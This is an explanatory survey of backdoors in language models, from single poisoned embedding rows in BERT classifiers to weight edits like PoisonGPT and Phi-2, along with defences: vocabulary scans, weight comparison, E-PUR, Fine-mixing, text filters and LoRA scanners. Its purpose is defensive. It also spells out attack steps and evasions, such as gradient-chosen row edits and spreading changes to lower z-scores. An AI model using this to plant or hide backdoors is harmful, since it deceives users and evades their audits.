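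A one-row backdoor meets only the weakest of the paper's definitions of undetectability, which applies to users who see only averages, such as accuracy or mean loss. If a measure lies between 0 and 1 for each text, changing one row can move its average by no more than the share of texts that contain the trigger. If the trigger appears once per million words and reviews are as long as IMDb's, this limit is 0.023 percentage points.

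Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can in principle remove a single-token trigger by blocking the token. Kaneko also proves that an attacker can't get cryptographic protection for a backdoor taught only through the labels of poisoned training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used could repeat the training and recover the rule. The theorem doesn't cover signature backdoors, because the attacker writes the signature checker directly into the model.

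Fine-tuning does not reliably remove signature backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so further training leaves it unchanged. Doing this to the whole model would probably expose the attack, because the user would find that fine-tuning had no effect.

A user with a reference copy of the original model can detect these backdoors by comparing the weights. The delivered model contains a signature checker that the original lacks, so the two files can't match, and a program can establish this in one pass through the weights. Comparing outputs doesn't work, because even someone with both models can't efficiently find an input on which they differ.

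Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors for two kinds of small network with one hidden layer that stay hidden even from someone who can inspect every weight and all the training data. They did this by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. BERT has no such layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but call it far from practical.

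Even these results don't rule out detecting a backdoor by comparing the model with a reference copy. They show that the backdoored model looks like one that honest training could have produced, but the inspector in the proofs doesn't have the file that an honest run did produce. A user with that file has the much easier task of checking whether two lists of numbers are equal, and the lists will differ if someone changed even one number after release.

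## 2020 to 2022: checks for an altered embedding and how well they work

An accuracy test misses an altered embedding row because the test texts do not contain the trigger. To find the row, a user can insert tokens into texts one at a time and check whether the label changes, or compare the weights with another copy of the model. The user can also leave the model unchanged and screen incoming texts. By 2022 researchers had tried all of these methods on poisoned BERT classifiers, with very uneven results.

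### Trying every word in the vocabulary

Kurita and colleagues proposed the simplest check in the same paper that introduced embedding surgery. They inserted each word of the vocabulary into a sample of texts, measured its label flip rate, and plotted that rate against the word's frequency in a corpus of books. Frequency matters because some words change a label for good reason. A common word like "excellent" may well turn a lukewarm review positive, but a very rare word that flips the label of nearly every text is much more suspicious.

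In the poisoned sentiment and toxicity models, the five triggers were clearly separated from the other rare words. The separation was less clear in the spam filter, where the attack had worked poorly. The scan is good at finding strong triggers but can miss weak ones.

Yang and colleagues recommend a similar test, in which the user inserts each rare word in turn into a small clean test set and compares the resulting accuracies. If half the texts are positive and half negative, a working trigger gives them all the same label and accuracy drops to 50%. The user doesn't have to know which label the attacker wanted.

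Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, suggest about 100 texts per word, and *WeDef* (2022) treated any word that flipped more than 90% of 100 texts as a trigger. For BERT's vocabulary, that takes

30,522 × 100 = 3,052,200

runs of the classifier. *BFClass* calls this impractical, which seems too harsh for a check that a user makes once. Fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 with three passes over 67,349 sentences means processing about 202,000 sentences, and each costs roughly three times as much as a plain run because training also computes gradients. The scan therefore needs about five times the computation of the fine-tuning.

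A tester could also run the test in two stages. The first stage would use only five texts from each class that the classifier labels correctly and with confidence, which takes 305,220 runs for two classes. Only tokens that flip the labels of all five texts in a class would need the full test, and a trigger with a success rate near 100% would almost certainly be among them.

*BFClass* also warns that harmless words can cause false alarms if they share a subword token with the trigger. Inserting single tokens instead of whole words avoids this because it tests each embedding row separately.

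The scan counts labels, so it needs a finished classifier. Someone who has downloaded a general-purpose BERT checkpoint must fine-tune it before scanning it.

### Triggers made of two words

Li and colleagues designed their two-token triggers to defeat this scan, since inserting one token at a time would not reveal them. In one of their examples, the model rated a film review 98% positive, both in its original form and with "cf" added, but 99% negative with both "cf" and "bb" added.

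BERT's vocabulary contains

30,522 × 30,521 / 2 = 465,780,981

pairs of tokens. At 100 texts per pair, the scan takes 46.6 billion runs. On a machine that classifies 1,000 short texts a second, the scan for single tokens takes 51 minutes and the scan for pairs about 18 months. For triggers of three tokens, there are 4.7 trillion combinations. A tester could try many pairs at once by putting dozens of tokens into each text, but that many odd tokens might change the label by themselves.

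### Comparing the file with a reference copy

A reference copy makes the search much easier. Suppose a user downloads BERT from a mirror and also has the official file. The two should be identical, so the user can subtract one embedding matrix from the other:

D = E′ − E.

If an attacker has altered one row, only that row of D contains nonzero numbers. Computing D takes 23.4 million subtractions, which a laptop can do in about a second. The user doesn't need a classifier, test texts or a guess about the trigger. The same subtraction works on the other layers, so it also exposes a two-word backdoor.

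Subtraction reveals the change even if the attacker has restored the row to its original length. In the earlier two-number example, the attack moved a row from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.753, 0.659). Both versions have length 1, but their difference is (0.153, −0.141), which has length 0.21.

The comparison becomes harder to interpret after legitimate fine-tuning, which changes the row of every token in the training data. Williams and Aletras found that SST-2 uses 42.1% of the rows in one version of BERT, so fine-tuning on it would change about 12,200 of them. A user who knows exactly which dataset the fine-tuner used can look for tokens that are absent from it but whose rows have changed direction. However, users usually don't know, and a dishonest fine-tuner could name the wrong dataset.

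### Embedding purification

In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang and colleagues describe a method for this situation called embedding purification, or E-PUR. It requires the official pretrained weights and a table of word frequencies, but not the fine-tuner's data. Let δᵢ be the difference between token i's row in the suspect model and its row in the official one, and let fᵢ be the token's frequency in ordinary text. The token's score is

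sᵢ = ‖δᵢ‖ / log max(fᵢ, 20).

The divisor estimates how far clean fine-tuning would have moved the row. Each time a token occurs in training, its row moves slightly, in varying directions. Zhang and colleagues model this as a random walk in which the distance from the start grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so common words should move only slightly further than rare ones. The floor of 20 keeps the divisor from approaching zero for words with very low counts in the frequency table.

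A trigger's embedding row breaks this pattern if the attacker replaced the row. Training the model on poisoned texts also breaks it, because these texts contain the trigger far more often than ordinary writing does.

Suppose the word "film" occurs 100,000 times in the reference corpus and fine-tuning has moved its embedding row by 0.5. Its score is that distance divided by the natural logarithm of the number of occurrences, which is 0.5/11.5, or 0.04. If a trigger occurs 1,000 times and its row has moved by 2, it has a score of 2/6.9, or 0.29. In a poisoned SST-2 classifier that Zhang and colleagues examined, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1.

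An attacker would gain little by choosing a more common trigger, because the logarithm grows slowly. Raising the frequency from 5,000 to 5 million does not quite double the divisor.

E-PUR resets the 200 rows with the highest scores, less than 0.7% of the table, to their official values, so it works without identifying the trigger's row. Most of the reset rows don't belong to the trigger, but resetting them does little harm. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with 100 rows, while resetting more than 1,000 lowered clean accuracy slightly.

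### Mixing in the official weights

If an attacker has altered one row of an otherwise honest classifier, resetting that row removes the backdoor. Many attacks also change deeper layers, so Zhang and colleagues combined E-PUR with a second method, Fine-mixing, which works on the rest of the model. For each weight, it makes a random choice:

wᵢ = the suspect model's value with probability ρ, and the official value otherwise.

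The user then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset (64 examples in most of the experiments). The random mixing disrupts both the backdoor and much of what the classifier had learned. Fine-tuning restores the classifier's performance, but nothing in the clean data teaches it the backdoor again. To choose ρ, Zhang and colleagues raised it from zero until clean accuracy passed a set threshold, which was 89% for SST-2.

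A user might keep part of a suspect model because they have too little data to fine-tune the official one well. Fine-tuning the official BERT directly on the same 64 examples gave an accuracy of only 76.1% on SST-2.

### Filtering the texts

Some defences leave the weights alone and examine each incoming text for signs of a trigger.

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for words that don't fit the rest of the text. It uses GPT-2 to compute a text's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. A word's suspicion score is p₀ − pᵢ, where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. It deleted the trigger "mn" from a sentence about an actor's jump from "little screen to big", but it also deleted the word "screen".

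Qi and colleagues tested ONION on 912 negative SST-2 sentences with a rare-word trigger. ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of them, and the attack succeeded on 18% of those. It left the trigger in the other 222, and the attack succeeded on all of them. Overall, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 38%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

STRIP relies on a backdoor trigger continuing to determine the model's prediction when the rest of the input changes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed the method for images in *STRIP*, and it missed fewer than 1% of images with a trigger. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) adapted it for text. The defender makes many copies of the input, changes each one differently, and computes the entropy of the predicted labels, a measure of how much they vary. If ten altered copies of a review get five positive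 and five negative labels, the entropy is 1 bit. If all ten get the same label, the entropy is 0, and STRIP flags the input because something in it seems to be determining the label.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, start from the same observation. They put an altered-row trigger into texts of 200 random words, and the classifier still gave the target label 99.98% of the time. In their filter, the defender uses the attacker's technique, picking a rare word and training its embedding row so that adding the word to an ordinary positive review lowers the probability of "positive" by a moderate amount, such as 0.1. A trigger should keep the probability high even after the defender's word is added, so the filter flags any text where the drop is too small. Chen and colleagues later used "cf" as the defender's word, which other teams had used as a trigger.

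The three filters need very different amounts of computation per text. RAP runs the classifier twice. STRIP runs it once on the original and once on each copy. ONION runs GPT-2 once on the whole text and once more for each word, which means more than 200 runs for a typical IMDb review.

The *RAP* experiments included classifiers with a single altered embedding row. The table gives the percentage of triggered texts that received the target label and got past each filter. Each triggered text contained one trigger, and the filter thresholds wrongly rejected about 1% of clean texts.

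| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 1.12 | 6.58 | 0.52 |
| Yelp reviews | 48.01 | 3.62 | 0.02 |
| Amazon reviews | 23.04 | 5.36 | 0.07 |
| Abusive tweets | 87.89 | 55.90 | 0.18 |
| Jigsaw comments | 68.82 | 27.23 | 9.67 |

STRIP works less well when the text contains only one trigger. It makes its copies by replacing some of the words, so some copies lose the trigger and get their correct label again. The labels then vary, as they would for a clean text. ONION works less well on abusive language because many insults are also rare words. It deletes them along with the trigger, and an abusive message without its insults looks inoffensive.

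### Results on SST-2

Zhang and colleagues tested these filters and their own method on an SST-2 classifier with one altered embedding row. They also tested fine-tuning on 64 clean examples and fine-pruning, which sets some weights to zero before fine-tuning.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.55 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.86 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.20 | 100 |
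| STRIP | 90.25 | 100 |
| RAP | 90.37 | 100 |
| ONION | 89.68 | 20.32 |
| Fine-mixing without E-PUR | 90.48 | 44.63 |
| Fine-mixing with E-PUR | 89.56 | 14.25 |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, an untampered SST-2 classifier gave the target label to 8.96% of negative reviews containing the trigger. Fine-mixing with E-PUR brought a backdoored classifier to within about five points of that rate. The repaired classifier also got about 10% of clean reviews wrong, so part of the gap may be ordinary error, and the repair may have removed the backdoor almost completely.

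Fine-tuning failed because the trigger's row gets no gradient from 64 ordinary reviews.

It is less clear why STRIP and RAP failed, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they failed against this attack. STRIP may have failed because of its weakness with single triggers. For RAP, the defender's word might have affected the output more than the trigger did, since each is a single trained embedding row and SST-2 sentences are short. The probability would then drop as it does for a clean text, and the filter would let the text through.

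Neither idea explains all the results. On the same dataset, the two filters stopped most of the triggered texts when the attacker had retrained the whole model around a one-word trigger, reducing the attack's success rate to between 11% and 22%. RAP had also caught nearly every altered-row trigger in its own team's experiments on longer reviews. The filters' failure to catch any triggered texts here may therefore be due to their settings, and this one table isn't enough to show that they can't detect embedding poisoning.

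ONION's results also varied. In the same experiments, it left an attack success rate of 54.73% for the retrained model, compared with 20.32% for the altered row. ONION does not use the classifier to decide which words to delete, so the gap probably comes from the choice of trigger word or threshold. It did not help against a whole trigger sentence, which reads naturally and still succeeded 98.87% of the time. In the *BadPre* experiments, Chen and colleagues found that two adjacent trigger words defeated it in most texts. When ONION deletes one, the other still makes the text look odd, so the perplexity hardly falls.

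### How much E-PUR contributes

Fine-mixing without E-PUR left the attack on the altered row with a 44.63% success rate. In that experiment ρ was 0.4, so the trigger's row kept on average about 307 of the attacker's 768 numbers, and later fine-tuning could not correct them.

A variant of Fine-mixing did even worse. It kept the weights that differed most from the official ones, rather than a random selection, on the theory that these held most of what the classifier had learned. The attacker's row had also changed a great deal, so without E-PUR the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. E-PUR reduced the rate to 13.55%.

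E-PUR also made pruning useful against attacks on the embedding matrix. Zhang and colleagues' averages imply that the three such attacks they tested had a success rate of about 11% after pruning with E-PUR, compared with 100% after pruning alone. So for an altered row, most of the benefit comes from restoring the row rather than from treating the other layers.

Adding E-PUR to Fine-mixing does not help in every case. For models poisoned with embedding surgery, the attack success rate was 11.71% with Fine-mixing alone and slightly higher, at 14.64%, with E-PUR added. Both rates are close to that of an untampered model.

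### Harder tasks and an attacker who expects the check

Fine-mixing was less successful on tasks that compare two sentences. BERT learns little about these tasks from scratch with 64 examples, scoring 64.95% on QQP and 49.95% on QNLI, where guessing gives about 50%, so the repaired model has to keep more of the suspect weights to be useful. Zhang and colleagues lowered the accuracy threshold to 80% and accepted a loss of about ten points.

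After Fine-mixing with E-PUR, the altered-row attack succeeded 15.40% of the time on QQP and 29.52% on QNLI. Yang and colleagues list the rates for untampered models as 0.06 and 0.12 in a column of percentages, but these are probably proportions (6% and 12%). Judging by their accuracy and F1 scores, those models mislabel roughly 7% or more of each class even without a trigger. The repaired models mislabel more, about 17% of clean pairs, so the QQP result may be just ordinary error. Some of the backdoor seems to have survived on QNLI.

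Backdoors in the deeper layers were harder to remove. When the attacker had trained a model from scratch to respond to a trigger sentence, the attack still succeeded on 88.71% of QQP pairs after Fine-mixing with 64 clean examples, and on 37.75% with 512.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack to evade E-PUR. They retrained the whole model on poisoned data with a heavy penalty on the size of the trigger's embedding row, which pushed the backdoor into the other layers. After Fine-mixing, this attack succeeded 21.85% of the time on SST-2, compared with 14.19% without the penalty. On QNLI the rates were 32.48% and 21.77%. The method is therefore less effective against an attacker who prepares for it, but still keeps much of its effect. An attacker who alters only one row is less able to evade E-PUR this way, because that row must change enough to carry the whole backdoor.

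### When the reference itself is in doubt

E-PUR and Fine-mixing both assume that the user can get clean pretrained weights from an official source. This is reasonable for a model such as BERT, of which many people have kept copies, when the attacker has fine-tuned the official model and uploaded a poisoned version. The assumption fails if the publisher, or an intruder, altered the weights before release. The suspect model and the reference then contain the same poisoned row, so their difference is close to zero and E-PUR gives the row a low score. Kurita and colleagues had already warned that downloaded weights can be trusted no more than their original source, and that auditors would need independent ways to find an attack.

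Users may also not know which version of a model the fine-tuner started from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, addressed this with a method called Fine-purifying, which replaces the random choices of Fine-mixing with an estimate for each weight. If δᵢ is now the change in a single weight, its score is

rᵢ = δᵢ² / Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ measures how sharply the loss on clean data curves as that weight varies. In theory, honest training moves a weight further where the loss is more sensitive to it. A weight that has moved a long way without such a reason gets a high score. Fine-purifying converts the score into a probability that the weight is clean, and keeps that fraction of the change:

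wᵢ = official value + P(clean | rᵢ) × δᵢ.

The researchers tested the score on embedding poisoning because they knew exactly which 768 numbers the attacker had altered. On average, 98.7% of the altered numbers ranked in the top 1% of all weights. Without the division by Hᵢ, the squared change put 95.4% of them there. Plain subtraction therefore finds an altered row nearly as well as the full score, even in a fine-tuned model.

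In these experiments, which used only eight clean examples per class, Fine-purifying reduced the success rate of embedding poisoning to 11.49%, compared with 17.67% for Fine-mixing. It also worked with the wrong reference model. When the researchers replaced the original BERT with a version adapted to financial text, their backdoor attacks succeeded 26.54% of the time on average, slightly less than the 28.80% with the right reference. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, using a legal version as the reference raised the rate from 18.40% to 26.98%. The researchers acknowledge that the method still fails if the backdoor was in the pretrained weights from the start.

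A user without a reference copy can take a cruder approach and replace every token absent from their own fine-tuning data with a single "unknown" token. The model would then never look up those tokens' rows, so an altered row among them would have no effect, but the user would lose whatever the model had learned about rare words. Li and colleagues point out in *BFClass* that many text classifiers replace rare words in this way, probably with little loss of accuracy.

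### Later tests of these methods

ONION remains a standard test for new attacks, partly because it is simple and doesn't need access to the model's weights. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) applied it to program code, where it looks for pieces whose removal makes the code more predictable.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION against several newer attacks on large language models. On a news classification dataset, one attack's success rate after filtering was between 26% and 50%, depending on the model. Sleeper still succeeded 100% of the time, and Paraesthesia, which is triggered by a text's emotional style, succeeded at least 98% of the time. ONION deletes individual words that look out of place, and a change of style may not introduce any. These results are little evidence of how well ONION works against rare-token triggers,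 which it was built to catch.

The published tests of E-PUR and Fine-purifying used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and their results may not hold for generative models. E-PUR depends on the link between a word's frequency and how far fine-tuning moves its row in the embedding matrix. That link might be much weaker in generative models that use the same matrix for input and output, because fine-tuning them moves every row.

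## 2023 to 2026: small weight edits in generative models and attempts to find them

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a tester can insert a token and count how many labels change. A generative model can answer one question in thousands of acceptable ways, so it is harder to tell a planted answer from an ordinary one. Attackers also have more to gain from generative models, because they can plant a false statement, a wrong web address in a program, or a command that an agent will run.

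### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Mithril named its account EleuterAI, without the "h". The altered model, PoisonGPT, generated the claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved much like the original.

Mithril made the change with ROME, a published method for editing one fact in a model. ROME changes a single matrix W in one of the layers:

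W′ = W + abᵀ.

Here b is a vector that responds to the subject of the fact, and a is the change in output that produces the new answer. For an input x, the output changes by a(b · x), so the edit hardly affects subjects for which b · x is close to zero. In GPT-J, W has 4,096 × 16,384 entries, about 67 million, or 1% of the model. The edit slightly changes almost all of these entries, although a and b together contain only 20,480 numbers.

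The company compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements, and their accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to notice, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the Moon landings. Comparing the file with EleutherAI's would have revealed millions of differences.

PoisonGPT was a demonstration, though *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security company AISLE, cites it as a sign that such attacks have already happened "in the wild". The demonstration doesn't establish that any product relied on the file or that the false answer would survive fine-tuning. The edit also had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked who first walked on the Moon could have discovered it by accident.

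### A planted output in Phi-2

To hide a text behind a secret trigger, an attacker needs a different kind of edit. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on 18 models with between 124 million and 31 billion parameters. The attacker chooses a trigger token and a target text, such as "PWNED", and then repeats four steps:

1. Give the model the trigger and compute a loss that is low when the model is likely to write the target text.
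2. Compute the gradient for every matrix open to editing, and pick the row with the largest gradient.
3. Move that row a short way against its gradient. The distance is α times the standard deviation of the row's numbers, with α = 0.05 in most runs.
4. From time to time, generate some text and stop if it contains the target.

If a row's numbers have a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, the row moves by 0.001 per step.

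This attack uses gradients to choose which rows to alter, whereas Yang and colleagues decided in advance to alter the trigger's embedding row. In Microsoft's Phi-2, the attack altered rows in the embedding matrix and in the separate output matrix that scores the next token. After 300 steps, which took under six minutes, the model produced the target output. The attack had changed 6,092 of the model's 2,779,683,840 parameters, or about 0.0002%.

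Other models were harder to alter. In the main runs, some of which were incomplete, 8 of the 18 models produced the exact target. Two more did so after Tanveer doubled α. The trigger also mattered, since only three of the four worked in Gemma-2.

The text "PWNED" is harmless in itself. A longer target output, a request for other software to run something, worked in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, but Phi-2 had not learned it after 10,000 steps. The models only wrote the request, and whether other software would act on it depends on what the surrounding agent software allows.

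### What eight prompts can show

To look for side effects, Tanveer gave the original and edited models eight fixed prompts. At each position in a prompt, the two models assign probabilities p and q to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

It is zero when the models agree exactly. The table covers the four models that reproduced the target and also went through this check.

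| Model | Parameters | Mean divergence | Positions with the same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.78 billion | 0.000015 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 0.133 | 87.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.926 | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.84 billion | 4.678 | 80% |

If the edited model gives probability ε to a token that used to have almost none, and scales down all the others to compensate, the divergence is −ln(1 − ε). Phi-2's figure corresponds to an ε of 0.0015%, and GPT-2's to 60%.

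Tanveer does not establish why GPT-2 drifted so much further than Phi-2. The location of the edits is a better explanation than model size, which can't be the only cause because Phi-4-mini is larger than Phi-2 yet drifted the most. The published measurements are enough to work this out.

For each row of a matrix, Tanveer measured the distance d between the original and edited versions. A row's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its distance exceeds the matrix's average. If only one of n rows has changed, the average is d/n and the standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n, so the changed row has

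z = (d − d/n) / (d√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1).

If only one row of a matrix changes, that row's z-score depends on the number of rows, not the size of the change. Phi-2's embedding and output matrices have 51,200 rows each, so the z-score would be √51,199, or 226.27. This is exactly the largest z-score that Tanveer reports for Phi-2, so a single row must account for practically the whole change in one of the two matrices. It was probably the embedding matrix, because a change to one row has rank one and would score 1 on another of Tanveer's measures, and the output matrix scored only 0.735. There were three outlying rows in all, so the attack seems to have altered one embedding row and two output rows.

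GPT-2's largest z-score was 137.86, which is possible only in a matrix with at least 19,000 rows. GPT-2's only matrix that long is its embedding matrix, which it also uses for output. Its three altered rows therefore changed the scores of three tokens at every position in every text. In Phi-2, a change to the embedding row could affect only texts that contained its token. Phi-4-mini's edits were in its middle layers, where every text passes through the altered rows.

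Eight prompts are weak evidence that Phi-2's ordinary behaviour is intact. If they were a random sample and none showed a difference, up to 31% of all prompts could still show one at 95% confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31. The comparison covers only the next token at each position in a prompt, but small differences can build up over a long answer. It also can't detect the altered embedding row unless a prompt contains that row's token.

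### Comparing an edited model with its original

A user with the original Phi-2 could find this edit at once, because its z-score of 226 is far above Tanveer's alarm threshold of 3. Spreading the change over more rows would lower the score. If k of n rows change equally, each has a z-score of √((n − k)/k), which falls to 3 when k is a tenth of n, or 5,120 rows in Phi-2's embedding matrix.

Tanveer also tried to plant targets while limiting the z-scores or spreading out the changes. None of the nine completed runs produced the exact target, although one of them used a model on which the unrestricted attack had also failed.

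The alarm is weak evidence of malicious intent. In a test on versions of Llama-3.2-3B, it was triggered by a model with edited middle layers (largest z-score 20.43), one trained on poisoned data (14.64) and one that had been honestly fine-tuned (14.08).

Weight edits without malicious intent are common on model hubs. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Any of these models could also have a backdoor among its changed weights. The usual edit leaves a regular pattern, though, because it removes one direction r, a vector of length 1, from the vectors that a matrix produces. If it also removes r from the embedding rows, each row e changes by −(e · r)r, which is a multiple of r. A row that changed in any other direction would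 stand out.

Format conversion can disrupt a backdoor by accident. When Tanveer rounded Phi-2's weights to 8 bits, the exact target no longer appeared. The test used a single rounding scale for each matrix, which is cruder than the usual GGUF formats, so the result doesn't show that converting a model makes it safe.

### A scanner that needs no original

Tanveer built a scanner for users who don't have an original copy of the model. It inserts rare and special tokens into bare and chat-style prompts, then searches the model's answers for requests to run programs or to download or open files, without carrying them out. The scanner labels the model "backdoored" if it finds a clear request and "suspicious" if it finds weaker oddities.

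The scanner labelled four of five altered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label does not help distinguish altered models from clean ones. A company that rejected every model labelled "suspicious" would reject all the clean ones.

A company that rejected only the "backdoored" models would have caught four of the five altered models and kept all 17 clean ones. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 34% and the false alarm rate as high as 16%, each at 95% confidence. Performance on new models could easily be worse, because Tanveer refined the rules on these models and some of the altered ones were versions of the same Llama model.

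The strongest verdict also requires a recognisable action. Tanveer made a ROME-style edit to a GPT-2 model so that it would write a piece of ordinary text, and the edited model received only a "suspicious" verdict. PoisonGPT's claim about Gagarin is also ordinary text, so it would presumably get no stronger verdict.

Now that models control software, it is natural to check the actions they take. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run harmful code. Another Microsoft team needed to edit as few as six neurons to backdoor an agent, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

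That team (Zeng, Severi and colleagues) also had two large language models inspect and run checkpoints. Bulut reports that GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of 103 unedited checkpoints but gave no verdict on the other 102, so, like Tanveer's scanner, it was better at detecting edits than at ruling them out.

### Turning a weight difference into a page of text

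Bulut studied a narrower task, in which a team has a trusted base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier. The team also has a brief of a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. A script turns the difference between the two sets of weights into a page of text, and a language model reads the page and looks for changes that the brief doesn't cover.

The experiments used Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. The backdoor's trigger was a project name such as "the Beech trial". When the name appeared, the model wrote code that sent the request to the wrong address, for example billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

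The page has two tables of 40 rows each. For the first, the script subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights in each layer and finds the main directions in which the layer's output has changed. If u is one of these directions and E is the embedding matrix, which Gemma also uses for output, then Eu contains one score for each of 262,144 tokens. The table lists tokens with unusually large scores. It can show that fine-tuning affected the word "invalid", but not whether fine-tuning made the word more or less likely.

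The second table supplies the sign. The script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks and feeds each token's embedding to part of the last layer, once with the base weights and once with the new ones. If m₀ and m₁ are the two outputs for token a's embedding eₐ, the scores are, apart from some scaling,

E(m₁(eₐ) − m₀(eₐ)).

The table lists the five tokens that rise most for each token a. On one backdoored model's page, "invalid" came first in the row for "test", but it was not among the five in that row for any of 22 clean fine-tuned models. A reader can infer that the backdoored model now tends to write "invalid" where an address should end in "test". The reader can't learn the trigger from the page, because neither calculation uses a prompt.

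GPT-6 Astra read each page with the brief and the example tasks, and estimated the probability that the update contained an unauthorised change relevant to security. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor, and only one when the brief permitted the new address.

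A false alarm rate of 2.2% would still be a burden if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 updates has a backdoor like this one. Out of 100,000 updates, the reviewer would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and nearly 2,200 clean ones, so roughly 26 of every 27 flagged updates would be clean.

The method also works best on the backdoor for which Bulut designed it:

| Backdoor | Models flagged |
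|---|---|
| Main redirect, 22% of training examples poisoned | 15 of 16 |
| Main redirect, 11% poisoned | 14 of 15 |
| Main redirect, 4% poisoned | 11 of 16 |
| Redirect to a new destination, .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character changed in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

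### A simple script and a direct comparison of outputs

Reading the page may not require a language model. Bulut wrote a short script that looks for a new word where a web address or path belongs. The script found as many backdoored models as the language model did, 40 of 47, but falsely flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across a wider set of reviews, the language model had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The script's threshold did not work on a larger model with 1 billion parameters, where the script flagged 17 of 27 clean versions. The language model flagged none of those and found all nine backdoored ones.

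Running the model detected backdoors at least as well as reading its weights. The base and fine-tuned models each processed the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a program listed the tokens that had become at least twice as likely after fine-tuning. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 40 when it used the weights (p = 0.07). It falsely flagged one of 160 clean models from the main set.

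None of the example tasks contained the trigger. The test still works because training on poisoned data also changes the model slightly when the trigger is absent, making "invalid" a little more likely everywhere. An altered input embedding row has no effect when the trigger is absent, so the list would be empty.

### Backdoored adapters

Many fine-tuners publish an adapter instead of a complete model. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Users download the adapter and add it to a base model they already have.

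Even a small adapter can carry a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes one in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained to recognise malicious prompts. Poisoning a small fraction of the training examples was enough to create the backdoor, and the model remained accurate on clean inputs. The trigger was a reference to a particular RFC, one of a numbered series of internet standards. References to other RFCs also activated the backdoor, but a similar-looking reference to an ISO standard did not, so a tester couldn't rely on arbitrary citations to find it.

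With Bulut's weight page, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, although it flagged 41 when it had the list from running the models. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in a text. The page's second table was empty because it examines a part of the last layer that the adapters did not change. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48.

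CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, from November 2026, presents a two-stage detector. According to Bulut, it first scores each direction that the fine-tuning writes into the model against the vocabulary, much as the weight page does. It then uses next-token probabilities to search for a trigger, but only in the models flagged in the first stage. This search can find an input that sets off the backdoor, which is evidence a weight page cannot provide.

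### Reconstructing the trigger

A model trained on poisoned examples may memorise some of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner lets the model generate text freely, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned training data. It then reconstructs the trigger from these pieces and from the model's output probabilities and attention patterns.

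Two later experiments tested whether models leak poisoned training text, but did not test the complete scanner. Tanveer sampled 39 texts from a model trained on poisoned data. The attacker's target phrase appeared in 31 of them, and the trigger in none. Neither appeared in the output of a model whose weights had been edited directly. That model had seen no poisoned training examples it could repeat.

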